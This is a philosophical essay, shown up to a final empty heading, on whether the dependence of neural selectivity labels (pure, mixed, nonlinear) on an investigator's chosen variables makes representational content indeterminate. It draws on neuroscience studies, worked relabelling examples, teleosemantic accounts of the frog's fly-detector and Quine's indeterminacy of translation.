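# Does the observer-relativity of feature labels make representational content indeterminate?

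## What a representation is and what it means to label one

Neuroscientists explain much of what brains do by saying that cells, or groups of cells, represent things, such as a face, a direction of motion, or an animal's position in a room. Researchers who study the inner workings of artificial neural networks explain them in much the same way. To find out what a cell represents, an investigator first decides which properties to vary and how to divide them up, then records the cell's activity under a range of conditions and works out which of those properties the activity varies with. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether the investigator's initial decision affects only the wording of the result, or whether there is no fact about what the cell represents until somebody has made that decision.

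*Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that fires both when a person reads praise in an email and when the person hears spoken praise. One laboratory might treat written and spoken praise as two variables, find that each raises the firing rate, and call the neuron "mixed". Another might measure the total praise the person receives in any form, find that the firing rate follows the total, and call the neuron "pure". Tye and colleagues regard both descriptions as valid.

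The laboratories have no reason to disagree about the recordings. If the firing rate depends only on the total of written and spoken praise, both will predict the same rate for every combination of the two, and no further recording with those stimuli will favour either prediction. "Mixed" and "pure" describe a neuron relative to a list of variables, and the laboratories used different lists. The difficulty starts when they say what the neuron represents. The first might say that it represents two things, written praise and spoken praise, and the second that it represents one, praise. These claims seem to conflict, but whether they do depends on what a representation is.

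### Vehicle, content and accuracy

A car's fuel gauge is a simple example of a representation. When the needle points to the halfway mark, its position is the *vehicle*, the physical state that does the representing. The *content* is what that position represents, that the tank is half full. The philosopher Frances Egan ties content to accuracy in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*. On her account, a state has content if and only if it represents things as being a certain way, and so there is a condition under which it is accurate. The needle at halfway is accurate if the tank is half full. If the float in the tank sticks and the car runs dry with the needle still at halfway, the needle misrepresents the fuel level. Its content has not changed, because the halfway mark still stands for a half-full tank.

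A representation causes things only through its vehicle. The current in the gauge's circuit can switch on a warning light, and the fact that the current represents a low tank adds nothing to its causal power.

In a brain, the vehicle may be the firing rate of one neuron or a pattern of activity across thousands. Neuroscientists are usually interested in *distal* content, which concerns things in the world, such as praise or a moving object, rather than the light and sound that reach the senses. A *label* is different from both vehicle and content. It is an investigator's description of what a neuron responds to or represents, and changing it does not change how the neuron fires.

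With a gauge, though, a new label can change the content. If drivers and manufacturers agreed to read the dial differently, the needle would represent something different. Hacohen and Vishne (2024), in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, use the gauge to make the point that the content of everyday representations always depends, at least in part, on the people who make and use them. Similarly, *Locating representations in the brain* notes that the symbol ">" means "greater than" because mathematicians introduced it for that purpose and people have used it that way since. But such conventions depend on people's thoughts, so thoughts can hardly get their own content from conventions. Many philosophers conclude that some content must be *original*, meaning that it doesn't depend on the intentions or conventions of outsiders. Hacohen and Vishne deny that the representations neuroscientists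 speak of have original content, but they leave open whether thoughts do.

### Why correlation is not yet content

On nearly every theory, a state must vary in some regular way with whatever it represents, but this variation is not enough to make the state a representation.

One reason is that any state correlates with many things. The needle moves with the fuel level, but also with the height of the float, the current in the wire and the weight of the car. Egan raises the same difficulty for theories on which a state means *cat* because cats cause it. Cats cause it by way of cat-like patterns on the retina, so the state could equally mean those patterns. A stranger case comes from *The retina is a somatosensory organ*. Pressure on the eye can make people see spots of light, which suggests that touch as well as light drives the retina's output cells. An investigator who relied on correlation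 alone would have to conclude that these cells represent touch too. Neuroscientists find that conclusion absurd, so they must be relying on something besides correlation.

Defining content by correlation also makes error impossible. Suppose a state means whatever causes it, and on a dark night a large rat causes the state that cats normally cause. The state then means *cat or large rat in the dark*, so it is accurate. To count the state as mistaken, we need a reason to exclude the rat from its content, and a list of causes does not provide one.

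Some signs cannot misrepresent what they indicate. In the panel discussion *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), the philosopher Edouard Machery gave the example of smoke, which is a natural sign of fire and cannot misrepresent it, whereas a map can misrepresent a city. Machery and Luis Favela had surveyed about 800 neuroscientists, psychologists, philosophers and other cognitive scientists for *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023). Machery said the neuroscientists were extremely unwilling to describe brain activity as misrepresenting anything, even when a picture of a house set off the response that faces normally produce.

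If neuroscientists use the word that way, the two laboratories in the praise example may not disagree. "Represents" in their papers would mean little more than "is a sign of", and one event can be a sign of many things. However, Rosa Cao, another philosopher on the panel, doubted that the survey's questions had captured the ways scientists confidently use the term.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence of representation that neuroscientists offer into four kinds. In the definitions that follow, s is the property of interest, r is the neural response and n stands for other properties. *Sensitivity* is I(s;r)/H(s), where the entropy H(s) measures how much s varies and the mutual information I(s;r) measures how far knowing r reduces uncertainty about s. If sensitivity is 1, an observer could determine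 s from r without error. *Specificity* is I(s;r)/H(r), the share of the variation in the response that s accounts for. *Invariance* is high when r stays the same as n changes and s does not. *Functionality* concerns whether later stages of processing use r, for instance to produce an action. The retina's response to touch might pass a test of sensitivity, but that alone would not show that the brain uses the response as information about touch.

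All four assessments depend on which properties the investigator includes. Pohl and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which the red apples tend to be ripe and the green ones unripe. A response to colour will then look like a response to ripeness. If the investigator adds a variety that can be green even when ripe, she can hold colour fixed and find that the response carries no information about ripeness. Pohl and colleagues treat the first result as a mistake that the second experiment corrects. The praise neuron is a harder case because neither laboratory overlooked anything. Both considered the same emails and remarks but divided them up differently.

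### Selectivity in single neurons

A neuron is *selective* for a variable if its response varies systematically with that variable. Its selectivity is *pure* if its response varies with only one variable in the investigator's set, and *mixed* if it varies with two or more. Tye and colleagues require the variables to be statistically independent, and they distinguish linear from nonlinear mixed selectivity. In the linear form, the firing rate is a weighted sum of the separate variables, as with the praise neuron. In the nonlinear form, no weighted sum reproduces the firing rate, as when a neuron fires to a cue in one context but stays silent in another. Some neuroscientists use the term "mixed selectivity" more narrowly. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reserves it for the nonlinear form, which would exclude the praise neuron.

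Laboratories assign these labels using statistical tests. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* fitted each cell's firing rate with a regression on two gaze variables. It labelled a cell pure if only one variable had a significant effect, at the conventional threshold of p < 0.05, and mixed if both did. A further test for an interaction between the variables determined whether a mixed cell was linear or nonlinear. The regression left out a third variable, duration, because an earlier model had given no reason to include it. Leaving it out was sensible, but "pure" in the results therefore means "pure with respect to these two variables". Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, say it is still unclear how best to design experiments that test for mixed selectivity.

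The issue affects more than a few unusual cells. Lorenzo Posani and colleagues analysed recordings from 43 regions of mouse cortex, which other researchers had made while mice turned a wheel to centre an image on a screen. According to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, the neurons' response profiles formed no distinct groups outside the primary sensory areas. The study has since appeared in *Nature* (Columbia University, 2026). Stefano Fusi, who worked on the study and is also one of Tye's co-authors, warned, "Don't reduce everything to the label you attach to neurons."

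Some apparent mixtures may still be single quantities that the investigator did not think to list. *Evaluating theories of neural information integration during visual search* contrasts the hypothesis that neurons encode arbitrary combinations of factors with the hypothesis that they encode quantities a task calls for, such as the expected value of an action. The expected value of a simple gamble is its payoff times the probability of winning, so a neuron that tracked expected value would look mixed to anyone who had listed payoff and probability separately. Recordings from many neurons could help distinguish the hypotheses, because the first predicts a wide variety of combinations and the second predicts that the same few will recur.

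### Population space and coding dimensions

Many neuroscientists now take the group of neurons, rather than the single cell, as the basic unit of representation. They describe its activity in a space with one axis for each neuron, where a single point gives the firing rates of the whole population at a given moment. Tye and colleagues give an example with three neurons and two variables, a stimulus S and a context C, each equal to 0 or 1. The four combinations of S and C give four points. If the neurons' rates are S, C and 1 − S, every neuron is pure, meaning that it responds to only one variable, and the points form a flat rectangle. If the third neuron's rate is instead 1 − (S + C)/2, which is linear mixed selectivity, the figure tilts but remains flat. If it is 1 − S × C, which is nonlinear mixed selectivity, the points form a tetrahedron.

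The shape affects what downstream neurons can compute from the signals. A neuron that adds up weighted inputs and fires above a threshold in effect divides the space with a plane. Suppose it has to fire only when S and C match. A plane can separate the two matching points from the other two in the tetrahedron, but not in the flat figures.

A *coding dimension* is an axis in this space along which the population's activity varies with one variable. It need not line up with any single neuron. Hacohen and Vishne describe two neurons whose rates depend on two variables X and Y:

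n₁ = ½X + ½Y

n₂ = ½X − ½Y

If X is 4 and Y is 2, the rates are 3 and 1. X can't be worked out from the first neuron's rate alone, since X = 5 and Y = 1 would also produce a rate of 3. But the sum of the two rates is always X, and their difference is always Y. So although each neuron is mixed, the pair has one coding dimension for X and another, at right angles to it, for Y. Hacohen and Vishne find roughly this arrangement, for colour and motion, in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of macaque monkeys.

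### Units, directions and features in artificial networks

An artificial neural network consists of units, each of which computes a number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. The activations of many units define a point in an activation space, which corresponds to the space of population activity, and a direction in that space corresponds to a coding dimension. Units can also be described by their selectivity. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* reports mixed selectivity in many units of a trained recurrent network, in which units feed back into each other over time. About 11.3 per cent of the units counted as mixed because they responded to both red and green stimuli. An investigator who treated colour as one variable would not have called them mixed on that basis.

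Researchers call a unit *polysemantic* when it responds to several seemingly unrelated properties. Early work on image classifiers suggested that single units encoded attributes such as *red* or *vertical edge*. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes how this view came into question as models grew. Many researchers now suppose that networks encode properties "in superposition", as almost perpendicular directions that each involve many units. A space has only as many exactly perpendicular directions as it has axes, but if it has many axes, it has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network could therefore use more directions than it has units, with each unit taking part in several. Researchers use *feature* for both the direction, which is a vehicle, and the property it responds to, which is a content.

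### The inference and three replies

The inference examined here applies to both brains and networks. Its premises are that a unit's label depends on the variables an investigator chooses, and that only the investigator's interests make one choice of variables right. Its conclusion is that no fact settles what the unit represents, which is a stronger claim than that scientists have yet to find out.

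Egan holds that the vehicles are real but that distal content belongs to a gloss, an informal description that scientists add to a theory to suit what they want to explain. Daniel Dennett's notion of a real pattern suggests that a label picks out something real if it captures a regularity that allows a description of the data shorter than a full list. Realists about content, including Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea, hold that facts independent of any interpreter, such as a state's function, fix what the state represents. On their view, using a different set of variables changes only the description.

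## How the choice of variables changes a neuron's label

For some neurons, the premise that labels depend on the investigator's variables follows from simple algebra. Two worked examples show this, and in both the label changes while nearly everything else about the neuron stays the same.

### Sums and differences

Take again the pair of neurons from Hacohen and Vishne:

n₁ = ½X + ½Y

n₂ = ½X − ½Y

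Suppose that X is the loudness of a sound at the left ear and Y its loudness at the right ear. An investigator who varies the loudness at one ear at a time will find that both neurons respond to both ears, and will label both of them mixed. A second investigator prefers to describe the sounds by their total loudness, U = X + Y, and by the difference between the ears, V = X − Y. In those terms the equations become:

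n₁ = ½U

n₂ = ½V

Each neuron now responds to only one variable, so both are pure. If X is 4 and Y is 2, then U is 6 and V is 2, and the rates are 3 and 1 under either description.

The labels differ because the investigators hold different variables fixed. If the first investigator raises X from 4 to 6 and keeps Y at 2, the rates go from 3 and 1 to 4 and 2, so both neurons respond. If the second investigator raises U from 6 to 8 and keeps V at 2, she has to raise X to 5 and Y to 3. The rates become 4 and 1, so only the first neuron responds.

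An investigator can always make a single neuron pure by naming a variable after whatever it responds to, but she can't do this for every neuron in a varied population while keeping her list short. For example, a third neuron with the rate ½X would be pure for X on the first list but mixed on the second, where its rate would be ¼U + ¼V. No other pair of weighted sums of X and Y would make all three neurons pure, because a pure neuron's rate has to rise or fall in proportion to one of the two variables, and these three neurons follow three different combinations of X and Y.

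Relabelling can also break Tye and colleagues' requirement that the variables be statistically independent. If X and Y are independent but X varies over a wider range than Y, U and V will be correlated, because a high X raises both. To meet the requirement, the second investigator would need to choose her sounds differently.

### A neuron that fires when two things differ

In the second example, A and B are things that can each be present or absent, such as a light and a tone. Cell R fires at 10 spikes per second when exactly one of them is present, and is otherwise silent. The table gives R's firing rate in each of the four conditions, and those of two simpler cells. C stands for "A and B differ", and 1 means "yes".

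| Condition | A | B | C | Cell P | Cell Q | Cell R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

An investigator who lists A and B as her variables will describe cell R's rate as 10 × (A + B − 2AB), which is nonlinear mixed selectivity because of the product AB. If she lists A and C instead, the rate is 10 × C, and the cell has pure selectivity. The two lists carry the same information. Anyone who knows A and C can work out B, because B equals A when C is 0 and is the opposite of A when C is 1. If the four conditions are equally common, A and C are also statistically independent, so the new list meets Tye and colleagues' requirement too.

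Changing the list has the reverse effect on cell Q, which fires whenever B is present. Q is pure under A and B but nonlinearly mixed under A and C, because it fires when exactly one of those two holds. Cell P is pure on both lists, but it becomes nonlinearly mixed if the investigator uses B and C. The choice of two variables therefore determines which one of the three cells is nonlinearly mixed.

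Some neurons respond to whether two things match, so C is less contrived than it may look. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes a task in which monkeys judged whether two successive numbers were the same or different. Some prefrontal neurons were selective only for the decision, and others were selective for the numbers or for a combination. If the researchers had listed only the first and second numbers as variables, the decision neurons would have looked nonlinearly mixed. The population's signal for "same" or "different" also carried over to pairs of numbers that had not been part of the original comparison.

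### What stays the same

When an investigator switches from variables A and B to A and C, she changes the table's row headings but not the firing rates. Cell R still fires at 10 spikes per second in the second and third rows.

The *rank* of the table also stays the same for any list of variables, because it depends only on the firing rates. Rank is the number of columns of firing rates left after removing, one at a time, any column that is a weighted sum of the others. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains the idea geometrically, saying that two lists of numbers lie on a line if one is a multiple of the other and span a plane otherwise. None of the columns for cells P, Q and R is a weighted sum of the other two, so the rank is 3. If cell R's rate were the average of the other two cells' rates, the rank would be 2.

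The choice of variables also doesn't affect what an observer can decode. From cell R alone, she can tell with certainty whether A and B differ, but she learns nothing about whether A is present, because the cell fires in one of the two conditions with A and in one of the two without it. On Pohl and colleagues' measure, with the four conditions equally common, the cell's sensitivity to C is 1 and its sensitivity to A is 0. Both values are the same whether or not C is on her list of variables, though if it isn't, she may never think to calculate the first.

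The same is true of populations of neurons. A readout that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the firing rates of cells P, Q and R can sort the four conditions into two groups in all 16 possible ways. One of these sortings separates "A only" and "B only" from "neither" and "both". An investigator may describe it as decoding C or as decoding a combination of A and B, but the weights are the same under both descriptions. Likewise, redescribing the trials would not move the separate coding dimensions for colour and motion that Mante and colleagues (2013) found in prefrontal cortex.

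So labels such as "pure", "mixed", "linear" and "nonlinear" do depend on the observer's choice of variables, but a neuron's responses and the information they carry don't.

### Prefrontal neurons in a memory task

Real experiments report both kinds of result together, and separating them takes some care. One example is a study of prefrontal cortex by Rigotti and colleagues (2013), which Burnston cites in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience* as evidence that mixed selectivity is widespread.

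The monkeys in the study saw two objects, one after the other, and had to remember both the objects and their order. In recognition blocks, a second sequence followed, and the monkey released a bar if it matched the first. In recall blocks, three objects appeared together, and the monkey had to look at the two it had seen, in the right order. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three, so the two tasks gave 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions. Rigotti and colleagues described each condition by three variables: the first object, the second object and the task.

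They analysed the activity of 237 neurons from two monkeys. Most were selective for at least one of the three variables, and many showed nonlinear mixed selectivity. One neuron responded to a particular object when it came first, and responded more strongly in recognition blocks. Another responded mostly to two of the objects when they came second, but only in recall blocks and only after a certain first object.

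Rigotti and colleagues then examined how much information the usual test for selectivity misses. That test compares a neuron's average firing rate in, say, recognition trials with its average rate in recall trials. They added noise to each neuron's data until the two averages were equal, while keeping the differences between individual conditions. A decoder reading the whole population could still identify the task, although it performed no better than chance early in the trial and improved as the monkey had more to remember. The usual test would also miss cell R in the table, because its average rate is 5 spikes per second both with and without A.

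They also estimated the dimensionality of the population's activity, meaning the smallest number of axes needed to locate all 24 conditions in the space of firing rates. Noise makes this number hard to measure directly, so they counted how many ways of sorting the conditions into two groups a linear readout could learn, and took the base-2 logarithm of that count. There are 2²⁴ possible sortings. As they gave the readout more neurons, the count approached this total, which corresponds to the maximum of 24 dimensions. To go beyond the 237 recorded neurons, they made extra ones by swapping the identities of the objects in existing recordings, after checking that this did not create dimensions artificially.

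A simulated population of pure neurons reached fewer than 8 dimensions because the variables allow at most seven. Neurons that respond only to the task can contribute one dimension, and neurons that respond to only one of the two objects can contribute three for each object.

In the recall task, which has 12 of the 24 conditions, dimensionality was close to 12 when the monkeys answered correctly and fell significantly when they made errors. The decoder identified both objects just as accurately on error trials, so the neurons still carried the information about what the monkeys had seen. The difference in dimensionality between correct and error trials remained when Rigotti and colleagues subtracted the linear part of each neuron's response, but became negligible when they subtracted the nonlinear part.

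Now suppose another investigator describes each condition with a single variable that has 24 values, one for each combination of objects and task. Every selective neuron becomes pure, because it has only one variable to respond to. The count of mixed neurons falls to zero, and the comparison with simulated pure neurons no longer holds, since pure neurons of the new kind could fill all 24 dimensions. Rigotti and colleagues noted that a population in which each neuron responded to just one condition would also have high dimensionality. They ruled out such a population because each recorded neuron responded to many conditions, a finding about firing rates that doesn't depend on how anyone describes the conditions.

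Changing the variables does not change the measured dimensionality or its fall on error trials. The decoder also identifies the task and the objects equally well, because each identification still sorts the same trials into the same groups. The fall is still explained by a change in the part of the response that adding separate effects of the first and second objects cannot produce, but calling this part "nonlinear" makes sense only if the two objects are the variables.

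Rigotti and colleagues' results might suggest that such neurons are common, but this is uncertain. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* looked for cells whose tuning to the same stimuli changed with the task or rule, and found only limited nonlinear selectivity in either region. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the studies' tasks and analyses, either of which can affect a neuron's label.

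### Choosing the conditions

To label a neuron, an investigator chooses which conditions to run, which variables to describe them with, and which statistical criterion the neuron must meet to count as selective. These choices have different consequences for the argument, but they are easy to confuse because each can change the neuron's label from pure to mixed.

Running different conditions changes the evidence. Suppose an investigator studies cell R without ever presenting B. The cell fires whenever A is present and is silent otherwise, so she labels it pure for A. A colleague then presents A and B together, and the cell stays silent, so the prediction that it would always fire to A was wrong. The colleague has discovered something the first investigator didn't know, rather than describing the same facts in different words.

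*Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* reviews an experiment by Aronov and colleagues on the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. Rats held down a lever while a tone rose from 2 to 22 kilohertz, and earned a reward by releasing the lever when the tone was between 15 and 22. The researchers varied how fast the tone rose to distinguish cells that followed pitch from cells that followed elapsed time. In the hippocampal area CA1, 5.5 per cent of cells fired at a particular point in the rise in pitch. But when the researchers played the same sounds to rats that had no task to perform, most of these cells did not respond. They tended to respond, though less strongly, if a reward followed the sounds. The label "selective for pitch" therefore fits these cells during the lever task but is misleading when the rats have no task.

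A later study explained hippocampal firing by actions instead of sounds. Zutshi, its first author, describes mice that used a rising tone to find the correct reward port as they ran down a track. Many hippocampal neurons fired in a way that did not depend simply on place, and Zutshi attributes this firing to the animals' plans for action, not to the tones. The University of Cambridge's *Hippocampal neuronal activity is aligned with action plans*, a summary of the work, concludes more broadly that cells may seem tuned to outside variables because those variables correlate with the progress of an action. One can calculate U and V from X and Y, but not an animal's plan from the pitch of a tone. A mouse can hear the tone and plan something else, so an experiment can favour one label, "plan" or "pitch", over the other.

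### Adding variables to the same recordings

Researchers often have more information about each trial than they use in a given analysis. When they include more of it, they can reclassify cells without new recordings.

*Hand position fields of neurons in the premotor cortex of macaques* reports recordings from 601 neurons in an area involved in planning movement, made while monkeys reached for food. The firing of 132 of these neurons depended on the position of the hand. An investigator who had tested only position would have called all 132 pure. The researchers also tested the direction and speed of the hand and the location of the food. At least one of these variables correlated significantly with the firing of 85 of the 132 neurons, so their label would change from pure to mixed, leaving 47 (36 per cent) pure.

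Counts from two visual areas of the monkey brain show a similar change. *Differential clustering of visual and choice- and saccade-related activity* examined 493 neurons in area V3A, of which 395 were visually selective. Of those, 244 also changed their activity with saccades, the rapid eye movements by which the monkeys gave their answers, so testing for saccades changed the label of about 62 per cent of the visual neurons from "visual" to "mixed". In the caudal intraparietal area, the same was true of 158 out of 243, or 65 per cent. Even the neurons that remained "visual only" might lose that label if more variables were tested. These counts leave out activity related to the monkey's choice, which appeared in 25 per cent of neurons in V3A and 46 per cent in the caudal intraparietal area.

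These numbers show that labels depend on the length of the list, but not that the choice of list is arbitrary. An analysis that includes only hand position treats a fast reach and a slow reach to the same point as the same event. Adding speed distinguishes the two, and can reveal that a neuron fires more during one than the other. A change of variables is purely a change of description only when both lists pick out exactly the same conditions, as they do in the worked examples.

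A longer list of variables doesn't always undermine the original label, either. In parts of the mouse cortex, researchers had found that an animal's movements could account for activity that seemed to reflect something else. *Anterior cingulate neurons combine outcome monitoring of past decisions* included movement in its analysis of another region and found that movement could not explain away the neurons' response to previous trials. Many of the neurons were mixed, because movement and trial history each accounted for variation in their activity that the other did not.

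Comparing percentages across studies is risky for the same reason. *Primacy of vision shapes behavioral strategies and neural substrates of spatial navigation* reports that 162 of the 174 marmoset hippocampal neurons that encoded any variable (93 per cent) were mixed. The researchers classified likely pyramidal cells by place, view and head direction, but likely interneurons by head and body movements. The percentage was almost the same in both groups, even though "mixed" meant different combinations of variables in each.

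### Setting the criterion

An investigator can change a neuron's label by changing the test, even with the same recordings and variables. Burnston notes that researchers often take a cell to represent whichever variable explains most of the variation in its firing. This test can never identify a neuron as mixed, because it assigns only one variable to each cell. If researchers instead count every variable with an effect of its own, they will often find several for the same cell.

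A neuron's label also depends on the details of the test. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* tested for nonlinear mixing only in cells it had already found to be mixed. Neither A nor B changes cell R's average rate, so cell R would not have counted as mixed or been tested for nonlinear mixing, even though its response to A and B is as nonlinear as a response can be.

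In *Working memory features are embedded in hippocampal place fields*, Varga, Petersen and colleagues (2024) studied "splitter" cells, which fire differently at the same spot depending on the route an animal has taken or is about to take. They found a continuum between the memory-related and place-related features of hippocampal neurons. Without distinct groups of cells, any cut-off is harder to defend, and the number of cells counted as splitters depends partly on where the investigator sets it.

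Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent test of the criterion in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*. They reanalysed their own group's recordings from 14 mice that chose between two juices, offered on the left and right in varying amounts. Of 9,347 neurons, 2,708 responded to differences between trials. The group had earlier tested these neurons against seven variables, including the value of each juice and the side the mouse chose, and had assigned each neuron to at most one. In the new analysis they kept the seven variables but used LASSO regression, which can assign several variables to a neuron but penalises using more than the data require. This time 48 per cent of the neurons encoded a single variable and 52 per cent encoded two or more. About 11 per cent encoded at least five.

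The earlier rule excluded mixed neurons, so the shift from none to a majority is less striking than it sounds. Livi and colleagues warn against reading too much into the new figures. Several of the variables were correlated, so a neuron that followed one could appear to follow another. They also counted a variable if it had an effect in any of several periods of the trial, so a neuron could be classed as mixed if it followed one variable before the choice and another after it.

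The change of criterion made little difference to the study's main question, which was whether the layers of the cortex differ. Neurons in the upper layers still tended to follow the values of the two juices, and those in layer 5 the side the mouse chose. A classifier could tell which layer a neuron came from with 78 per cent accuracy, using only the neuron's responses to four of the variables.

The seven variables also contain a real case of pure redescription. One pair of variables is the value of juice A and the value of juice B. Another pair is the value of the juice on the same side of the head as the recorded neurons and the value of the juice on the opposite side. Anyone who knows where juice A was can convert one pair into the other. Suppose juice A is worth 6, juice B is worth 2, and a neuron's firing follows the value on its own side. It will follow the 6 when juice A is on that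 side and the 2 when the juices swap places. The neuron is pure when described by side but nonlinearly mixed when described by juice, because the effect of each juice's value depends on where the juice is. Both descriptions fit the recordings equally well, provided that the description by juice includes the interaction between value and position.

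## Relative, underdetermined and indeterminate content

The descriptions by side and by juice fit the recordings equally well, which might suggest that no fact settles what the neuron represents. Philosophers have long debated a similar conclusion about frogs. The frog is a better test case because the rival accounts of what its brain represents disagree about when the frog makes a mistake.

### The frog and the fly

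In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described how the frog's eye responds to small, dark, moving objects. When such an object crosses its field of view, the frog shoots out its tongue. Around a pond these objects are usually flies, so the frog usually gets a meal, but it will also snap at an air-gun pellet. In *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, Bergman (2021) asks what the state linking the frog's eye to its tongue represents. It might represent that a fly is there, that food is there, or only that something small and dark is moving. For simplicity, suppose the state is the firing of a single cell.

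If the cell represents whatever makes it fire, its content is "fly or pellet", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. It also arose in the earlier example of the cat and the large rat.

Many philosophers exclude the pellet by appealing to natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, on these theories, a representation's content depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it, and a thing's function is usually whatever selection favoured it for doing. Bergman states a basic version, on which a state has the content *p* if past selection has made it so that the state is supposed to occur only when *p*, and if each other state in the same family is supposed to occur under a different condition. The second condition excludes requirements such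 as oxygen in the air, which are the same for every state in the frog's brain. Snapping at flies helped the frog's ancestors survive and snapping at pellets did not, so "pellet" is not part of the content.

However, the basic theory still allows all three original candidates. The frog's ancestors ate because their cells fired at small dark moving things, because those things were often flies, and because flies are food. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* describes this indeterminacy problem as probably the most prominent objection to teleological theories, and credits Jerry Fodor (1990) with first formulating it.

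Karen Neander arranges the candidate contents in a series. The frog tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and flies in order to track food. She calls contents near the start "low" and those near the end "high". Manolo Martínez points out that each end has an advantage. Suppose a frog snaps 100 times, at 90 flies and 10 specks of mud. The cell is accurate all 100 times if it represents small dark moving things, but only 90 times if it represents food, though each accurate firing then gets the frog a meal. The basic theory gives no reason to put reliability above nourishment, or the reverse.

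Ruth Millikan prefers high contents, because the frog's response does its job only if there is food to catch. Neander prefers low ones, because a frog that snaps at a speck of mud is working as it should. Both have trouble saying how high or low the content should be. Neander objects that, by Millikan's reasoning, a male hoverfly that chases an infertile female misrepresents her. Neander's own reasoning seems to make the content the pattern of light on the retina rather than the moving object.

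Bergman concludes that the frog's state has no determinate content on this scale, and that this result does not count against a theory. One of his reasons is that philosophers disagree about which answer a good theory should give. That is fairly weak evidence, since people also disagree about questions that have answers, and our intuitions about frogs may be poor. He does not extend his conclusion to human beliefs, arguing that their place in a network of inferences can make their contents determinate.

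### Ways in which content can be unsettled

"Indeterminate" is easily confused with several other descriptions of the frog's cell. The clearest way to tell them apart is to ask whether the cell is accurate when a pellet makes it fire.

| Content | How it would look in the frog's cell | Is the cell accurate when a pellet makes it fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Underdetermined | The content is either "fly" or "small dark moving thing", but the evidence that would decide between them is lost | There is an answer, but nobody can find it |
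| Indeterminate | No fact about the frog, its ancestors or its pond favours either content | There is no answer |
| Vague | The content is "small dark moving thing", and "small" has no exact limit | Yes for a tiny pellet, but there may be no answer for a larger one |
| Disjunctive | The content is "fly or pellet" | Yes |
| Relative to an index | The content is "food" for one explanatory purpose and "small dark moving thing" for another | No for the one purpose, yes for the other |

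An *index* is something a speaker must supply before a claim is complete. Whether a woman is tall may depend on whether the speaker is comparing her with jockeys or basketball players, but once the speaker has said which, there is usually an answer. Egan treats the content of the frog's state in the same way. In a reply to a reader in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she writes that a theorist may interpret the state as meaning "fly" to explain the frog's role in its environment, "food" to explain its survival, or "small dark moving thing" to explain how the prey-catching mechanism works.

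A disjunctive content such as "fly or pellet" is determinate. The objection to it is that it is the wrong content, because responding to a pellet would then not count as an error.

Vagueness is closer to indeterminacy, and many philosophers consider it one kind of indeterminacy. Bergman uses the comparison to argue that indeterminacy need not ruin a theory of content, since vague words are meaningful and useful. The comparison partly fits the frog's case. A fly makes the cell accurate on all three readings, and empty sky makes it accurate on none. The pellet falls in between, much as a man with thinning hair is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. But a more exact vocabulary would not remove every kind of indeterminacy. According to Nimtz (2005), philosophers who think that reference is indeterminate think it would remain so even in a language with no vague or ambiguous words.

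### Quine's translators

The best-known argument for that stronger kind of indeterminacy comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his thought experiment. A translator meets a man whose language she doesn't know at all. A rabbit runs past and he says "Gavagai". She guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", and tests her guess by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?" He agrees when she points at another rabbit and disagrees when she points at an owl. A second translator guesses "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part". The man's answers support both guesses equally, because undetached rabbit-parts are present whenever a rabbit is.

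The first translator might point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask the man whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If he says yes, "gavagai" seems to mean the whole rabbit. But the second translator can take his phrase for "is the same as" to mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then the answer fits her dictionary too. Quine argues that translators can make up for a change in one dictionary entry by changing others.

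Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had found only the underdetermination that also affects physics. More than one physical theory can fit all the evidence, but nobody infers that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation has a further problem. Even if we settle on one theory of nature, and so on all the physical facts, translators can still disagree, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either translation. Quine believed that the physical facts determine all the facts, so he concluded that the translators' question has no answer.

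His reply depends on his view that the only facts relevant to translation are the speaker's dispositions to agree or disagree with sentences in various circumstances. If facts about the speaker's brain, or about how the speaker learned the word, also count, it is no longer obvious that the evidence would support both translators equally. Anyone who claims that a neuron's content is indeterminate likewise has to say which facts could bear on its content, and then show that those facts don't determine it.

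Both translations of "Gavagai" are true on the same occasions and differ only in what they take the word to refer to. Quine argued separately that translations can differ even over whether a whole sentence is true. The distinction matters for neurons because a cell's firing resembles a sentence more than a word, in that it can be accurate or inaccurate but usually has no parts that refer to things. Take cell R from the earlier table, which fires when exactly one of A and B is present. "A and B differ" and "exactly one of A and B is present" are accurate in the same conditions, so they are like the two translations of "Gavagai". "Fly" and "small dark moving thing" are accurate in different conditions, because a moving pellet makes only the second accurate.

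### What "observer-relative" can mean

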